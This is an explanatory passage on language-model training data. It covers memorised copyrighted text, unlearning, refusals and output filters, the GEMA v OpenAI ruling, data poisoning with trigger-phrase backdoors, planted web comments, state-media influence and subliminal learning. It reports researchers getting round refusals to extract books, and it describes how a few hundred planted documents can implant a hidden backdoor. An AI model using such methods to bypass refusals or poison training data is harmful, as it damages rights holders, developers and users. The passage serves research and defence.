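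A model can also memorise an author's sentences from quotations elsewhere in its training data. The seven largest models in the study, from Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, both of which contain well-known lines that are quoted all over the web. Removing the novel from the corpus would not remove those quotations, and Hubble's figures suggest that a few dozen copies are enough for an 8-billion-weight model to show clear signs of memorising a passage.

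Finding copies of a known text is easier than finding every document on a subject, because a program can search for the exact words. Wei and colleagues searched their corpus for text that matched their insertions and removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. A manual check found few mistakes among them. When a short insertion matched too many unrelated documents, they dropped the insertion, but a developer who has to exclude a particular song or poem can't do that. An exact search can also miss copies with scanning errors, altered spelling or missing lines.

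A developer who finds a quotation on an otherwise harmless page can exclude only the quoted sentences from the training loss, as in token filtering, and still train on the rest of the page.

### Unlearning a book

After a model has trained on a book, the developer can try to make it forget. Eldan and Russinovich tried this with the Harry Potter series in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They trained a copy of Llama 2 7B further on the books and compared it with the original to find the tokens that the books made more probable. They then fine-tuned the original model to predict generic alternatives in those places. The resulting model usually continued prompts about Harry as though he were an ordinary character. But when Lynch and colleagues tested it in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), it answered questions about the series roughly as well as the original. Those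 questions tested knowledge of the story, so the results don't show how much of the exact wording the model retained.

Hubble allows a more precise test of unlearning exact wording because the passages come from pretraining, the number of copies is known, and a matching model never trained on them. Wei and colleagues took book passages that appeared 256 times each in their largest model's training data and tried to make the model unlearn half of them while keeping the rest. The unlearning would succeed if the targeted passages became as improbable as in the matching model and the rest stayed as probable as before.

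RMU, circuit breaking and SatImp, a method from 2025, all failed to reach the target, even with many settings tried for each. All three made the unwanted passages less probable but also weakened the model's memory of the passages it was supposed to keep. SatImp came closest. Using the second half of the passages as the text to preserve, instead of Wikipedia articles, didn't solve the problem, and RMU and circuit breaking did worse.

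The two halves were a random split of the same kind of text, so the damage suggests that the methods suppressed recall of such passages in general and couldn't single out particular ones. A publisher who wants one book removed might accept this, but each request could also stop the developer's model from recalling other text that it should quote exactly, such as poems or laws.

Even a successful result would show only that the model had become unlikely to reproduce the passages, and further training often brings back what a model seemed to have unlearned.

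### Refusals and output filters

Companies also train assistants to decline requests for copyrighted text. This training changes the weights to alter the model's response, without removing the stored passage. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection it gives by trying to extract books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel each model reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches in a single run.

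| Model | Share of the book extracted | Did the researchers have to get round a refusal first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Claude initially refused to reproduce the book, but its weights contained nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 began refusing again at the end of the first chapter, so its low score doesn't show that it had stored less of the book. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they used different settings for each model and didn't try to extract as much as possible.

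The novel is also an extreme case. The team tried eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude reproduced almost all of two of those books and of two older ones that are out of copyright. The team informed the companies in September 2025, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems three months later. All the models tested date from 2025, so the figures don't cover the models that have since replaced them.

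Refusal training therefore makes the text less likely to appear but doesn't remove it from the model. In the safety experiments of Maini and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics weakened refusals, so a refusal to recite may not survive further training either.

An output filter compares the model's answer with a collection of protected texts and blocks the answer if it contains too long a matching passage. The company running the model can add a book to the collection within minutes, and because the filter doesn't change the weights, it doesn't damage the model's other abilities. But anyone who runs their own copy of the weights can leave the filter out. The filter must also allow for small differences, because one that looks only for long exact matches would miss a song with a wrong word in every line. A looser filter catches more of these near-copies but also blocks more legitimate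 quotation.

### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court case raised the question of whether hiding the text is enough. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich largely ruled in its favour. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had obtained them from GPT-4 and GPT-4o with simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. In some tests they used versions of the chatbot that they had set up as lyrics experts, with web search turned off.

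Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that the court considered the songs recognisable despite mistakes in the output, because the mistakes were mostly near the beginning or end. The court also thought the matching text was too long and complex to be a coincidence.

The court held that memorised lyrics are legally a copy, even though they exist only as numbers spread through the weights, because someone can make them visible again. GEMA didn't have to show where in the model each song was. The court accepted that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to assemble a training corpus, but not the copies that end up in the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output. Responsibility could pass to a user who provokes the model into reciting a text, but asking simple questions doesn't count as provocation.

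OpenAI objects that the ruling misunderstands the technology. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company maintains that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. The measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that this is true of most books, with a few exceptions. For some texts, the probabilities encoded in a model's weights are high enough to reproduce page after page.

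The ruling isn't final. The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Austrian newspaper Krone also mentions the appeal in *Juristische Niederlage für KI-Musikgenerator Suno*, its report on the Regional Court's similar judgment of 31 July 2026 against the music generator Suno. That judgment is also open to appeal. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* contrasts the Regional Court's idea of a copy with the approach of the English High Court, which ruled on an image generator in November 2025. Ahmed and colleagues note that two US courts had found by January 2026 that training can be fair use, but that neither group of plaintiffs had shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

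The Munich court issued separate orders forbidding OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models and in its chatbot's answers. A reliable output filter could satisfy the order about answers, but not the one about models. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised how hard it is to remove text from a trained model, yet still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. If the order about models survives the appeal, OpenAI would need either a licence or models without the lyrics in their weights. To train such models, it would have to find the songs on every fan page and lyrics site in the corpus.

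## How little unwanted data can defeat careful selection?

Developers select training data from documents that other people wrote, and some of those people may want to influence the model. Someone can plant documents that teach a model a hidden response to a particular phrase. A government can publish so much ordinary text that it shifts what models say about politics. Text generated by another model can also carry a trait that no reader would notice. A filter built to find a subject, such as specialised biology, could miss all three kinds of text.

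### A hidden response from 250 documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they can miss the behaviour. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant a backdoor, perhaps 0.1%, which would become impractical as datasets grew.

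Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. For the two smallest sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

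They measured the response by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not form.

The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. If each planted document had 1,000 tokens, their share of the corpus would be

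250 × 1,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000096

or about one part in a million. The actual documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share was 1.6 parts in a million. In the smallest model's corpus, the same number of documents made up about 35 parts in a million. The share fell more than twentyfold between the two, with little effect on the result.

The team found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, when they resumed training an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They found it again when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but included some examples in which a trigger led to compliance. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples were needed to make the trigger work. A developer who relies on fine-tuning therefore faces the same threat, although a fine-tuning set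 is small enough to inspect more closely.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of unwanted data in a larger corpus. Another likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to teach the model a different response to it.

### What a constant number means for a filter

A filter that catches 95% of 5,000 planted documents would leave 250, regardless of the size of the corpus. If someone planted 50,000, the filter would have to catch more than 99.5% to leave fewer than 250.

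If poisoning succeeded only when planted documents reached a fixed share of the corpus, a larger corpus could contain more of them without harm. At a threshold of 0.1%, a corpus of 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, could contain up to 260,000 planted documents, and a corpus ten times as large could contain 2.6 million. If the threshold is instead a near-constant number of documents, the limit is a few hundred in both cases. A larger crawl also reaches more pages where someone could have planted text. If planted documents grow in proportion to the corpus, a filter that misses a fixed fraction of them lets more through as the corpus grows, so it protects the model less.

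Documents on an unwanted subject that a filter misses may do little harm when each contains different facts, but planted documents all teach the same response. Planted documents may also resemble one another. If they do, the filter's mistakes aren't independent, and it could catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

The figure of 250 applies only to simple behaviours like those in the experiment. A model that writes gibberish after a certain phrase has not changed what it claims about anything. Implanting a false claim took Slocum and colleagues about 1 to 5 million tokens, compared with 420,000 for this backdoor. The two experiments differ in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that thousands of pages contradict a false law of gravity, while no ordinary page contradicts an invented link between a phrase and gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours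 need more documents.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Planted text has an effect only if it reaches the corpus. Many websites let visitors post comments, so outsiders can add text to other people's pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such text would survive collection and filtering. They replaced existing comments with planted text in saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

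Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the replacement comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed all the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of pages could therefore carry planted comments into the corpus, roughly twice the share of documents that Wikipedia supplies to Dolma 3 (0.067%). The estimate comes from one crawl and one set of filters, and it may be too high because some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

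These filters judge whole pages, so a planted comment can get through if it sits on the same page as a well-written article. Removing near-identical documents did not help. When a model rewrote the text, as some developers do to improve a corpus, about two-thirds of the planted claims remained. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the article, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and checking for text added between crawls.

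They also tested how such text affects a model. They pretrained models on data that included a small amount of text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this score, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size for three shares of planted text.

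| Weights | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Here too, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so 0.01% of the smallest model's data was about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-weight model's data was about 284,000. The effects were similar, +9.5 and +11.1, although the second model is eleven times larger. Other pairs in the results match less closely.

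Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the preference, especially in the larger models. Graf and colleagues report that less than 15% of the effect remained in the two largest models, but this is true only at the highest share of planted text. At the two lower shares, the largest model kept 18% and 21% of the effect. These remainders are only two or three points, and the test used 20 comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so some of them could be due to chance.

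### State media in the corpus

A government that controls its country's press can influence a corpus without planting anything, because its text is plentiful and free to read. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in Chinese in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long stretches of the same wording as in 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content.

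About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. This is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name.

Blocking official websites would remove little of this text, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026), the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary pages until they look like general information. A developer could filter out documents that contain the phrases, but this would remove up to a quarter of the Chinese documents about some institutions, along with the accurate information in them.

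The problem can be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, and random web pages. They then gave each version the same English post-training and asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, so the change doesn't come only from training on more Chinese.

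This shift remained after post-training, whereas clean fine-tuning removed most of the preference for a company in Graf and colleagues' experiment. The English examples may have had little influence on answers in Chinese, and the political text was also added late, to a model that had been trained on little Chinese. Because the political text was added late, the experiment with it can't show how much 1.64% of a full corpus would matter if mixed in from the start.

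Evidence from commercial models is indirect. When nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language if the country's press was less free. The political science site Good Authority reports the same pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries.

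These comparisons can't separate the effect of state media from other differences between languages, including censorship of critical text and the developer's own post-training. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and base their case on the consistency of their results. The effect of a corpus's ordinary political balance is equally hard to separate from that of post-training.

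### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference to another model through text unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. A developer who distrusts the web and has a trusted model write the training text instead could therefore still introduce unwanted preferences.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. Then, without giving the instruction, they fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

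Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that the two models shared at the start. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let the student start from weights θ₀ and the teacher have weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave it the preference. If J describes how the output for some input changes with the weights, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ. When the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

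Δθ = η Jᵀ(Jδ)

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

δ · Δθ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, so imitating the teacher's number lists can also move the student toward the teacher's animal preferences. If the student started from different weights, δ would be only part of the difference between the two outputs, and the result would no longer follow. The argument assumes small steps and a teacher whose weights were changed, so it applies only loosely to experiments in which the teacher just has an instruction in its prompt.

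### Must the two models share a starting point?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this more closely in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small Pythia models. These come in versions that differ only in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave the animal the teacher favored a higher probability than any comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

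| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is far stronger when the models share a starting point, but it can occur without one. Sharing only the initial random weights was much less effective than sharing the whole pretrained model. Generating training text with an unrelated model should therefore reduce the risk but not remove it.

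Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in larger OLMo models. The preference these lists transfer is spread across the number frequencies of the whole set, so a filter that examines documents one at a time can't detect it.

The effect is also unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found meaningful transfer from an ordinary instruction in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), one student model named the wolf in 50% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

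Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on LoRA and disappears when all the weights can change. Later experiments partly contradict this. Feng, Springer and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that had a preference for cats. A fully fine-tuned student then named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when the student had far more lists to learn from. Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning too.

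Here, limiting how much the weights could change made side effects larger, though a developer might expect the opposite. This may be because a restricted update favours a simple, general change, such as a liking for cats, over many small adjustments to the numbers.

In the main experiments, the biased teacher generated all the fine-tuning lists. The experiments therefore don't show that a few hundred such lists in a large corpus would have any effect, and the result for 250 planted documents may not apply to them. The risk is greatest when a developer trains one version of a model on large amounts of text from another version, which is a common way to make training data.

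Ordinary prose can also carry a preference. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and researchers remove every answer in which rules or another model detect the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, even when the teacher is from a different model family. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces in this text, which people and models could often identify. A better filter might therefore help with prose, even though it can't with numbers.

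### What changing the weights can repair

Once a developer knows what has gone wrong, changing the weights takes much less work than cleaning the corpus and training again. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the preference for one company over another. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text also weakened the language-switching backdoor, but it did so slowly, and how much depended on how the planted text had been spread through training.

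They did not test whether their backdoors survive the full post-training that commercial models receive, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor during pretraining that made models produce gibberish, and found that it survived both training on example answers and preference training in models with up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they planted theirs after pretraining.

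The harder task is discovering the backdoor. A developer can measure a general preference by asking the model about it, but a backdoor shows only when someone uses the trigger. Post-training on clean data might remove the backdoor by chance, but the developer could not confirm this without knowing which trigger to test.

Examining a model's internals could help detect hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared students that had learned preferences from number lists. Its method, weight lens, identified nearly every student's preference from the weights alone. When an image generator used a student to process its prompts, the method also found preferences that did not show in the pictures. Morgulis and Hewitt instead checked the data. They froze a model and trained a single vector, added to its activations, to make it reproduce the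 suspicious lists. They then used the resulting output to describe the hidden bias accurately. They had created the bias with the same kind of vector, which probably made it easier to recover.

Where state media has influenced a model, a developer can fine-tune it to give more balanced answers, but would have to do so in each affected language. Waight and colleagues warn that making answers agree across languages could hide the most visible sign of the influence without removing it.

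A developer who finds planted documents after training could also use them as a forget set for unlearning, though none of these studies tried this. Unlearning often suppresses what a model has learned without removing it. That might be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but if the weights are openly released, further training could bring the hidden response back.
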